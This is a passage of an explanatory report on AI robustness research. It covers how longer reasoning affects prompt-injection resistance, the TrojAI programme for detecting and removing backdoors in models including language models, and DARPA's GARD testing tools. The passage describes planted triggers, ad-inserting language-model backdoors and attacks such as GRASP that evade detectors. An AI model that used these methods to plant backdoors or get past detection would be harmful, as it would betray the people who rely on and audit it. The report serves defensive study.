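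Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models. They cut off the reasoning at a fixed limit, or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. When they raised QwQ-32B's limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of injected instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The model also got better at keeping secrets contained in its prompt. Longer reasoning hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests, much as Zaremba's group had found.

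The picture changed when Wu's group examined the reasoning itself. In a test of prompt injection, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. A simple formula shows why length can be dangerous. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, then the probability that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

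1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p at one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attack. An injected instruction that appears in the reasoning does no harm if the model then ignores it, but a password that appears there does harm as soon as an attacker can read it. Hiding the reasoning would prevent some leaks, but it wouldn't help if the model can call outside tools while it reasons. In a simulation of such tool use, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens and in about 87% when the limit was 8,000.

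Studies from 2026 also disagree on whether longer reasoning makes models safer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, models had to piece together a harmful request from information spread through a long text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The harm in this test was easy to miss, and reasoning gave the model a chance to notice it. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* found the opposite effect when it disturbed models' inputs. Its measure of alignment breakdown rose to 20.8% at a reasoning depth of 2,048 and to 33.1% at 4,096.

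Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several messages. Most held up better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Long reasoning also made the models overconfident, so a defence that relied on their stated confidence failed.

Poisoned training data is a harder case, because the model may have learned its way of reasoning from that data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a planted behaviour of inserting advertisements survived about 80% of the time, however long the model reasoned. When the attacker planted a false idea instead, raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens reduced the attack's success by 12%, but the flawed reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

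Some models reason in lists of numbers instead of written words, which saves computation. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found them generally more vulnerable than models that write their reasoning out. In text-only models, misleading text at the start of the input, especially numbers, strongly disturbed the hidden reasoning. In models that also accept images, the hidden reasoning barely changed under attack, but removing it often made little difference to the answer, so it may have contributed little to begin with.

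*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier work that found long chains of thought can draw a model's attention away from the image and towards the text. If so, a longer chain may just elaborate on an early misreading of the image.

The effect varies across commercial models. The table gives the success rates of prompt injections against several Claude models. The first four rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the last two in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5.

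| Model | Test | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Coding, one attempt | 18.3% | 31.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use, one attempt | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Tool use, within 100 attempts | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, share of all attempts | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 5 | Coding, share of all attempts | 0.56% | 0.41% |

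Extended reasoning more than halved the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding, but more than doubled it against Sonnet 4.5 in computer use. Anthropic couldn't explain the result for Opus 4.6 on tool use, because an outside company ran that test and kept the scenarios private. The last two rows suggest that changes to the model can matter far more than reasoning time, since Opus 5 without extended reasoning resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 with it. Part of that gap may come from the attacker, which had practised on earlier models.

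### What reasoning can't supply

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to behave safely under attack. The model must be able to separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data. There must be rules for what is allowed and how to settle conflicts, and the model must know them. It must also be able to apply the rules to particular cases, including cases unlike any in its training. They say longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules, and doesn't fully solve even that.

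In the arithmetic task, the researchers met the other three conditions themselves. The markers separated the attacker's text from the problem, and the prompt stated an unambiguous rule. Harmful requests often lack such a rule. An agent reading a web page may have no reliable markers, so it has to work out which sentences to obey.

The model must also perceive the input accurately enough to apply any rule to it, a requirement that the list doesn't state explicitly but that altered pictures make clear. A model that mistakes a coot for a swimmer can follow its instructions perfectly and still choose the wrong label.

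The general part of this defence is therefore the model's check of its input against a stated rule, which can work on both text and images without a list of expected attacks. The other requirements depend on the input. Images need a hardened encoder, which brings back the perturbation budget and the burden of adversarial training. Web pages need a dependable way to mark who wrote what, and harmful requests need clearer rules. Speech would presumably need its own hardened encoder against noise added to the signal, but neither Zaremba's group nor McDonald's tested sound.

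Go programs have a rough equivalent of longer reasoning, since they can examine more positions before each move. More search protected the hardened versions of KataGo against some attackers but not others, and the search still relies on the same network to judge each position. Malware detectors that score a file in a single pass have no reasoning or search to extend.

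## Detecting hidden backdoors across domains: the TrojAI programme

The defences described so far mostly assume that the model is sound and that the attack arrives with the input. A backdoor is inside the model itself, and the usual accuracy check can miss it. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose training data includes a few extra pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign".

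In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to find such backdoors. A parallel programme at the defence research agency DARPA worked on common ways to test defences. TrojAI started in 2020 with image classifiers and later added object detectors, text models, game-playing agents, cybersecurity models and large language models. Many of the same teams competed in several domains, which makes TrojAI the most direct large test of whether one kind of defence generalises across them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that defences generalise only to a limited extent.

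### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

TrojAI assumed that an organisation receives a finished model without the training data and has to decide whether to trust it. A detector examines the model, sometimes using a few clean examples, and returns the probability that it contains a backdoor.

The test team trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. Each round covered one task, and most rounds had a training set, a test set and a holdout set of models. The test team published the training set with the answers. NIST kept the test set hidden, ran the teams' detectors on it without internet access, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, which let them adjust a detector to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

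The backdoors differed by domain. In pictures of traffic signs, the trigger could be a coloured polygon or a colour filter over the whole image, and some polygons worked only on one kind of sign or in one position. In object detection, where a model draws a box around each thing it recognises, a patch could make the model miss one zebra in a herd. In text models, the trigger was a planted word or phrase. In one simulated world, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, a cross-shaped pattern of lava made a compromised agent walk into it. For PDF malware detectors, the trigger was a combination of 3 to 30 file properties, such as the page count, and the test team used only combinations that a working PDF could have.

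NIST initially scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. Confident wrong answers raise the score sharply. In the image round of August 2020, one detector scored 6.19, about nine times that baseline, although it could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones to some extent.

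The programme therefore switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The overconfident detector had an AUC of 0.71. AUC is a fairer test of a method, but a buyer checking a single unfamiliar model also needs to know what score should count as an alarm, which AUC does not provide.

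### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

The teams converged on two methods, called weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model.

In a typical version, a team collects many models that it knows to be clean or compromised. For each layer, it calculates summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. It then uses these figures to train an ordinary classifier to distinguish clean models from compromised ones, which can then check a new model quickly.

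A team from the University of California San Diego explained why a backdoor might leave such a trace. If a trigger works on every picture, the model must assign a much wider range of inputs to the attacker's chosen class than to the other classes. The last layer has one row of weights for each class, and the row for the attacker's class tends to contain unusually large positive weights. A simple statistical test can check whether one row's total is an outlier.

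*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses the weights themselves instead of summaries. The version in the final report subtracts the weights of a clean reference model, keeps the 1,000 most informative weights, and fits

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · t + b)),

where t is the list of the model's selected weights, and w and b are numbers learned from the training models.

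The order of the weights complicates this. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, moves many weights to new places in the list but doesn't change the network's answers. The 500th weight in one network may therefore not correspond to the 500th in another. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes the problem but discards their positions.

Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit-reading networks trained from scratch, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on vision transformers. But when all the models had started from the same pretrained network, their units already lined up, and sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one common design. The best version of the method therefore depends on how the model was trained, which a buyer may not know.

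### Reconstructing a trigger in a picture

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the input that would set off the backdoor. For a patch on a picture, the detector looks for a mask m and a pattern p that form the altered picture

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

Here x is a clean picture, and the mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, with 1 where the pattern p covers the picture completely. The detector starts with several clean pictures of one class and calculates how each number in m and p affects the model's answer. It then adjusts these numbers in small steps until the model assigns all the pictures to another class, while keeping the mask as small as possible. If a small patch changes the answer for nearly every picture, the model probably has a backdoor.

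This is almost the same calculation that attackers use to make adversarial examples. The main difference is that one patch has to work on many pictures.

With 100 classes, there are 9,900 pairs of original and target class to try. K-Arm, a tool from a team led by Purdue University, briefly searches each candidate class and then concentrates on those where the patch is shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier tools. TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI International, favours patches made of few separate pieces, because an unconstrained search tends to produce scattered specks. It also generates several different candidate patches, and a final classifier assesses their shape, colour and effect.

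Object detection required another redesign. A model may propose many boxes for each image, and the trigger may affect any of them. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, while the programme allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN limits the search to polygons and drops unpromising boxes as it goes, so it finishes in a few hundred seconds.

### What had to change for text

A search that adjusts pixels in small steps can't do the same with words. PICCOLO, another Purdue tool, solves this by representing each word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. An ordinary word has a probability of 1 for itself and 0 for every other word. The unknown trigger starts as a mixture of many words, whose probabilities the search can adjust in small steps.

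The result is usually a blend of words that can't be typed as text, so PICCOLO treats the most probable words only as possible parts of the trigger. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any one of them. On 3,839 models, it reached an AUC of about 0.9 without needing to recover the exact trigger.

A related tool, DBS, pushes the mixture towards real tokens. It gives token i the weight

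wᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. At 0.1, the higher-scoring token gets 99.995%. A low temperature from the start would commit the search to the first plausible token, so DBS lowers it gradually.

Large language models needed another approach because the attacker's target could be any text instead of one of a few labels. Purdue's BAIT searches for the attacker's planted reply rather than the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence also learns to predict each word in it from the words before. For every token in the vocabulary, BAIT adds that token to ordinary prompts as the start of a reply and checks whether the model predicts the next tokens with unusually high probability. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared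 with 0.61 for the methods it was tested against, and scored a perfect 1.00 in the programme's first language-model round.

That round was easier than the score suggests, because its backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply. In one example, the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would complete the phrase as soon as it saw "mercury". The test team later planted subtler backdoors, in which a model answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement it made up to suit the topic. BAIT would probably do worse on these, since it relies on the attacker having chosen a fixed sentence.

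### Detection scores by domain

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in selected rounds. A dash means their main results for that method don't include the round.

| Domain | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
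| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Text: positive or negative reviews | March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Text: finding names | May 2021 | – | 0.92 |
| Text: answering questions | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Agents in a fixed lava world | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents in a randomised lava world | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PDF malware | December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
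| Android malware | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Both methods did well in most domains, but a high score in one round did not guarantee a high score in the next. The score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75 between the two object-detection rounds. The earlier round used two model designs and a single dataset, while the later one was more varied. On network traffic, neither method did much better than it would on a much harder problem, even though the test team had simply turned the traffic into small images and given them to ordinary image networks.

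The scores of 1.00 for agents in the last column came from an SRI method that measures how small changes in what an agent sees affect its choices, without reconstructing a trigger. A compromised agent lacks the strong reaction against stepping into lava that a clean agent shows.

These figures probably overstate performance. They are the best of many submissions, and the main results for the two methods leave out six later detection rounds, including the one with the made-up advertisements. The perfect language-model score is also based on only 12 hidden models.

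### Weaker backdoors

The backdoors in TrojAI's official rounds nearly always worked, but an attacker may not need that reliability. A trigger that works one time in ten is enough for someone who can keep trying. A less reliable backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant and may be harder to detect.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested the existing detectors on such models, which the test team had trained but left out of the official rounds. For question answering, they used models whose backdoors scored below 0.75 on a measure of how closely the answers matched the attacker's. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors' AUC fell surprisingly little, by a median of less than 0.05.

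The result for large language models was worse. Four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC on the official round. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, each working less than 95% of the time, their scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but a fairly small change in the attack was enough to defeat a detector that had scored perfectly.

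### Why detectors did not carry over

Part of the difficulty is that a patch, a phrase and a pattern of lava have no common form, so each domain needs its own way of searching for a trigger. Model structures also differ, and a summary of the weights that reveals a backdoor in one design may not do so in another. Reese and colleagues conclude that the general technique could stay about the same across domains, but adapting it took the teams significant work.

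Detectors often failed to generalise even within a domain. The test team ran detectors from three image rounds, all using artificial pictures of traffic signs, on models from the other rounds. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team improved with practice, and its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December 2020 ones. Many detectors also scored better on the published training models than on hidden ones, which is a sign of overfitting.

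Detectors were fairly robust to changes in a model's design or the source of its data, but very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. This is a problem in practice because the attacker chooses most of these settings and the buyer may never learn them.

One such choice affected detection in a separate experiment, in which researchers who already knew the trigger used a simple linear test to try to recognise an active backdoor from a language model's internal activations. The average AUC was 0.998 when training had always placed the planted reply directly after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text.

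Large models are a particular problem for weight analysis because a backdoor can be spread across more weights, with a smaller and less detectable change to each. Suppose a backdoor has to shift some total inside the network by 10, and each weight involved multiplies an input of 1. With 1,000 weights, each must change by 0.01, but with a million, each needs to change by only 0.00001. Tiny changes to many pixels can fool an image classifier for the same reason. In a test with the same data and type of trigger, detection got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues caution that bigger models also give the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more example models.

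Weight analysis needs example models, which limits how easily it can be applied to a new domain. The early image rounds came with about 1,000 training models each, while the first language-model round had 12. Even so, most teams adapted their methods to work with few or no compromised examples.

Attackers can also adapt to detectors. A team at Indiana University built an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds around the trigger so that a step-by-step search is less likely to find it. GRASP got past trigger-inversion detectors without weakening the backdoor. TrojAI's rounds included relatively few such advanced attacks, so the scores in the table are little evidence of how well the detectors would work against an attacker who knows which one to expect.

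### What generalised, and what combining detectors added

Some detectors did work beyond the conditions they were built for, though in each case the new task was closely related to the original. SRI's method for agents scored 0.98 in the randomised lava world without adjustment. The linear method scored up to 0.99 on small clothing classifiers when the triggers in the test models differed from those in the training models. BAIT kept its perfect score on a revised version of its round.

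TABDet, another SRI tool, went a little further, though only within text. It converts the outputs of models that classify sentences, answer questions and find names into a common format, so that one detector can learn from all three.

The test team also tried combining detectors from different teams. The argument for this goes back to a jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If five detectors are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

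In nine rounds of image and text models, the test team trained a second program to combine the probabilities from the best individual detectors. A combination had the lowest cross-entropy on the test models in every round, but the team apparently fitted the combinations to those same results. On the holdout models, which are a fairer test, a combination had the lowest cross-entropy in only five rounds. In one round on product and film reviews, it cut cross-entropy from 0.241 to 0.152. In a round that mixed three text tasks, the better combination had a cross-entropy of 0.487, higher than the best single detector's 0.391.

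The test team suspects that the detectors were too alike, which would fit the way similar purifiers failed on the same pictures. The average correlation between two detectors' answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds. But this measure exaggerates their similarity, because two accurate detectors will agree whenever both are right. The correlation between their mistakes would be more informative.

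A later study found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, so running several groups in parallel had a measurable benefit. In the nine-round test, however, the best single detectors were still more dependable than combinations on unfamiliar models.

### Natural trojans

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had tampered with. A classifier trained on pictures of cows standing on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass can then make it output "cow". TrojAI calls such accidental shortcuts natural trojans. They resemble the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples, and an attacker who discovers one can use it much like a planted trigger.

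Ex-Ray, from the Purdue team, tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones. It looks for the smallest set of internal units that accounts for the difference between two classes. Swapping the activity of those units between pictures of the two classes should make the model assign each picture to the other class. If two people differed only in their noses, for example, swapping the noses would swap their identities. Ex-Ray then finds the units that a suspicious patch acts on. If these are largely the same units, the patch is probably imitating a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to one earlier scanner made it 17% to 41% more accurate.

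An attacker could presumably try to avoid detection by choosing a trigger that resembles a real difference. Someone who plans to use the model may not care where a weakness came from. TrojAI's scoring counted flagging a natural trojan as a mistake, but the flaw could still be worth fixing.

The test team made its models accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples so that planted backdoors would be easier to tell apart from ordinary weaknesses. Natural triggers were common in the August 2020 round, which had no adversarial training. Detectors might therefore raise more false alarms on ordinary models than on most of TrojAI's.

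A planted backdoor and a natural weakness have different origins, but the same search can find both because in each case a small change controls the model's answer. A tool built for one can therefore help with the other, but this doesn't show that the same mechanism inside the network produces both.

### Removing a backdoor

In its last years, TrojAI also asked teams to repair compromised models, since throwing away an expensive model is a costly response to an alarm. It scored the repairs by fidelity:

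fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before] × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a model that had no backdoor, fidelity depends only on accuracy.

One approach, selective amnesia (SEAM), retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then restores the normal task by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

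The best image result came from an SRI network that works while the model is running. It compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with that on 300 reference pictures, and corrects the activity if necessary. With the network in place, the backdoors worked only 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 96% or higher. The final report gives the fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. SRI had trained the network on 288 similar traffic-sign classifiers, so the network might do much worse on unfamiliar models.

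Repairing language models was much harder. On a leaderboard from December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors in its repaired models still worked about 66% of the time. NIST's example submission had a fidelity of 0.45. Another entry cut the attack success rate to about 40%, but its models' score on a general-knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

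Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. If the alarm was false, repair can also make a sound model worse.

### Speech, larger models and agents

TrojAI did not test speech or other audio models, although speech backdoors exist. It also left out advanced reasoning models, agents built on language models, and the larger leading models. Reese and colleagues put the cutoff for these larger models at about seven billion parameters, though the largest models in their datasets had nine billion.

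The text triggers were specific words and phrases. The programme did not try a text equivalent of the colour filter, such as a particular writing style. In separate work described in the final report, test team member Keltin Grimes and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to a whole topic, such as computer science, however the user words the request. These backdoors have no single trigger word for a search to find.

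While the programme was still running, its manager, Kristopher Reese, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* that it was making great strides in proving that the problem was not "unsolvable". The final report, however, describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be as subtle as the context of a conversation.

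## A common way to test defences: the GARD programme

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme ran alongside TrojAI. It dealt mainly with altered inputs, though it also covered poisoned training data. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA complained that most defences worked only against particular attacks, and it refused to fund more of these. It wanted a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), programme manager Hava Siegelmann compared the intended defences to the immune system, which fights off an attack and remembers it.

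DARPA planned four years of work. Every team building defences had to protect models that take still images and models that take sound, video or both. Text was optional. The tests would start with a single sensor, move on to several, and end with mixtures such as sound and video. The call for proposals excluded game theory and AI strategy as general subjects, so even complete success would have left language models, malware detectors and Go programs largely untested.

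### Two measures for every domain

DARPA needed scores that meant the same thing for a photograph and a recording. Let N be a model's accuracy without an attack and P its accuracy under attack with no defence. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B with an existing one. The two main measures were

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P).

DFOM, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that the new defence recovers. DIBD is the accuracy the new defence recovers divided by the accuracy the existing defence recovers. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, the existing defence raises it to 30%, and the new one raises it to 70%, then DFOM is 60/80 = 0.75 and DIBD is 60/20 = 3.

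In the first phase, teams had to exceed 0.3 on DFOM and 1.3 on DIBD. By the last phase, the DFOM target was 0.95, and the DIBD target was 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. The target of 100 is strange because, in the example above, even a perfect defence could reach it only if the existing defence raised accuracy from 10% to no more than 10.8%. DARPA may have expected existing defences for sound and video to be nearly useless, but a team could miss the target simply because an existing defence worked a little.

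### Armory, ART, APRICOT and the broken defences

In December 2021 DARPA released a set of shared tools from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. The central one is Armory, a test bed for running attacks against defences. A researcher writes a configuration file that names the data, model, attack and defence, and Armory runs the test inside a container, a software package that behaves the same way on different computers. Armory takes its attacks and defences from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that began outside GARD, and because they all follow ART's format, a researcher can replace one without rewriting the rest.

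*APRICOT* (2019) introduced a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Each patch is meant to make an object detector detect an object that isn't there. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which tested a patch defence on the collection, describes it as having 1,011 photographs and 60 patches.

A printed patch can't be changed to attack a new defence, so GARD added a second collection, DAPRICOT, whose scenes contain green screens and records of the lighting. These let testers insert a patch designed for the model they are testing. On a scale where 100% means perfect detection of the object the attacker wants, one undefended detector scored 5.7% on APRICOT's printed patches and 91% on the strongest inserted ones. Some of the gap has other causes, since many of the printed patches were made for different detectors and the inserted ones avoided any loss of quality from printing.

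Google Research contributed a set of defences with known faults for researchers to practise breaking. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD by then, hoped that open testing would improve defences as it had improved cryptography. According to DARPA (2021), researchers often believed that a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that a slightly different attack defeated it.

### One evaluation from start to finish

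Armory's *Scenarios* describes a test in which a classifier sorts satellite photographs into 45 kinds of scene, and a person checks the results briefly or not at all. The attacker wants to hide something or draw attention to the wrong place. To simulate a physical attack, the test requires the attacker to prepare in advance a single change that works on many photographs. The change can be an inconspicuous pattern over the whole picture or a patch covering up to a quarter of it.

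Armory first runs the classifier on clean photographs, and it gets 93% right. The pattern cuts this to 6% and the patch to 23%. Armory then repeats the test with JPEG compression as the defence. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changes, at 92%. Under attack, it is 40% with the pattern and 21% with the patch. The DFOM for the pattern is

(40 − 6) / (93 − 6) ≈ 0.39,

and for the patch it is

(21 − 23) / (93 − 23) ≈ −0.03.

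JPEG compression would therefore have met the first-phase DFOM target against the pattern, but it made the patch slightly more effective. The patch results also show a flaw in DIBD. If JPEG counts as the existing defence, an excellent new defence that restored accuracy to 90% would score (90 − 23) / (21 − 23) = −33.5.

Even the 0.39 is probably too generous, because the testers built these attacks against the undefended classifier.

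Armory's tests also covered MP3 compression for speech and video compression for video. The last column of the table shows DARPA's formula applied to the results. The formula also works for error rates, where lower is better, because the signs cancel.

| Task and attack | Measure | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with compression | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs, pattern | Accuracy | 93% | 6% | 40% | 0.39 |
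| Satellite photographs, patch | Accuracy | 93% | 23% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Videos of actions, changes of about 1/255 | Accuracy | 92% | 0% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Videos of actions, changes of about 4/255 | Accuracy | 92% | 0% | 23% | 0.25 |
| Videos of actions, patch on 10% of the picture | Accuracy | 92% | 2% | 1% | −0.01 |
| Speech recognition, added noise | Word error rate | 10% | 46% | 53% | −0.19 |
| Tracking pedestrians, patch | Overlap with true position | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

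Compression helped against faint changes to pictures, but it did nothing useful against patches and made the speech recogniser slightly worse.

Other scenarios cover speaker identification, traffic signs with poisoned training data, and object detection in satellite images and simulated streets. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* shows that the developers later added scenarios for poisoned audio and for tracking several objects at once, and were still preparing evaluations in October 2023. None of these scenarios covers text, malware or games.

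Two scenarios tested whether a second sensor protects a model, with different results. In one, a classifier combined radar with ordinary satellite pictures, and a patch on 5% of either input cut its accuracy from 58.3% to zero. In the other, set in simulated streets, a small patch cut the score of a camera-only detector from 0.43 to 0.19, but the score of a detector that also measured depth fell only from 0.51 to 0.48. This is weak evidence that the depth sensor helped, because the test used ten images and the attacker could change only the colour picture.

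### Why a test bench is easier to share

Armory can use different code for speech and photographs and still be a good test bench, as long as both tests start and report their results in the same way. A general defence, however, has to keep the model's answers correct in both domains, and a common file format does not help with that. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar bench built by other engineers, which also lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences.

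Although Armory provides a shared test bench, the attacks it runs aren't equally strong. It limits a patch to 25% of the picture in one scenario, 15% in another, and 100 by 100 pixels in a third. For speech, the noise must be more than 20 decibels below the signal, or less than a hundredth of its power. For poisoned traffic signs, the limit is a share of the training pictures. For the inconspicuous pattern on satellite photographs, Armory leaves the limit to the testers' judgement.

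DFOM puts all these results on one scale, but the score still depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change the input. Raising the limit on changes to video from about 1/255 to 4/255 lowered the score for compression from 0.88 to 0.25. The gap between 0.88 for video and −0.19 for speech is therefore weak evidence of which is easier to defend.

The measures of success don't match either. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%. One attack in Armory's speech tests reached 103%. That attack was meant to produce a chosen phrase, but the score measured only how much the transcript differed from the correct one. Carlini and Wagner required an exact match with the chosen phrase, so they might have counted many of the same recordings as failures.

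### The cost of an adaptive test

Interchangeable parts work well for stored attacks, but somebody has to design an adaptive attack for each defence. TrojAI could test every detector on the same hidden models because the backdoors were already in them. Armory's rules for most scenarios call for adaptive attacks, which are much harder to automate. DARPA also told teams in its call to rely on published attacks rather than invent new ones, though the test bed's builders could adapt published attacks to a scenario.

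Even researchers who attempt an adaptive test can get it wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Such attacks had by then become the expected standard for image defences, but many speech recognition defences had never faced a thorough one, according to *WaveGuard* (2021).

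Computing time also limits testing. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) used GARD's test for speaker identification and kept the test small because some attacks need hundreds of optimisation steps. Armory tests often used 100 inputs or fewer. If an attack succeeds on about half of 100 inputs, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, compared with about 31 points for ten inputs.

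The same problem occurs with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 language-model defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found average success rates of about 92% against defended web agents, counting only attacks that achieved their final goal.

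### What the Defense Department received

In 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

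The identifiable parts of the handover are mostly test tools. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists ART and Armory among the software for its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC initially focused on image classification and object detection, a narrower range than GARD's own tests covered. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes a selection of ART's methods adapted for Defense Department testers.

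Two Six Technologies stopped developing the original Armory in 2024. DARPA and JATIC both funded its replacement, according to Two Six Technologies' *armory-library*. The new version concentrates on attacks against finished models, with poisoning planned for later. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* shows only 61 downloads in a month and lists the last recorded change as July 2025. ART is downloaded far more often, with about 28,000 downloads in a month according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, though some are by automated systems. The latest release listed there is also from July 2025.

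There is little sign of the general defence DARPA wanted in 2019. Turek said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against added noise and physical attacks, but gave no scores. The outputs listed in DARPA's *GARD* are the test bed, the toolbox, the patch photographs and the practice defences. If a team had recovered 95% of lost accuracy on images, sound and video, DARPA would have had good reason to announce it. GARD probably produced useful defences against particular attacks, but its lasting contribution seems to be better testing.

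### From defending models to attacking vehicles

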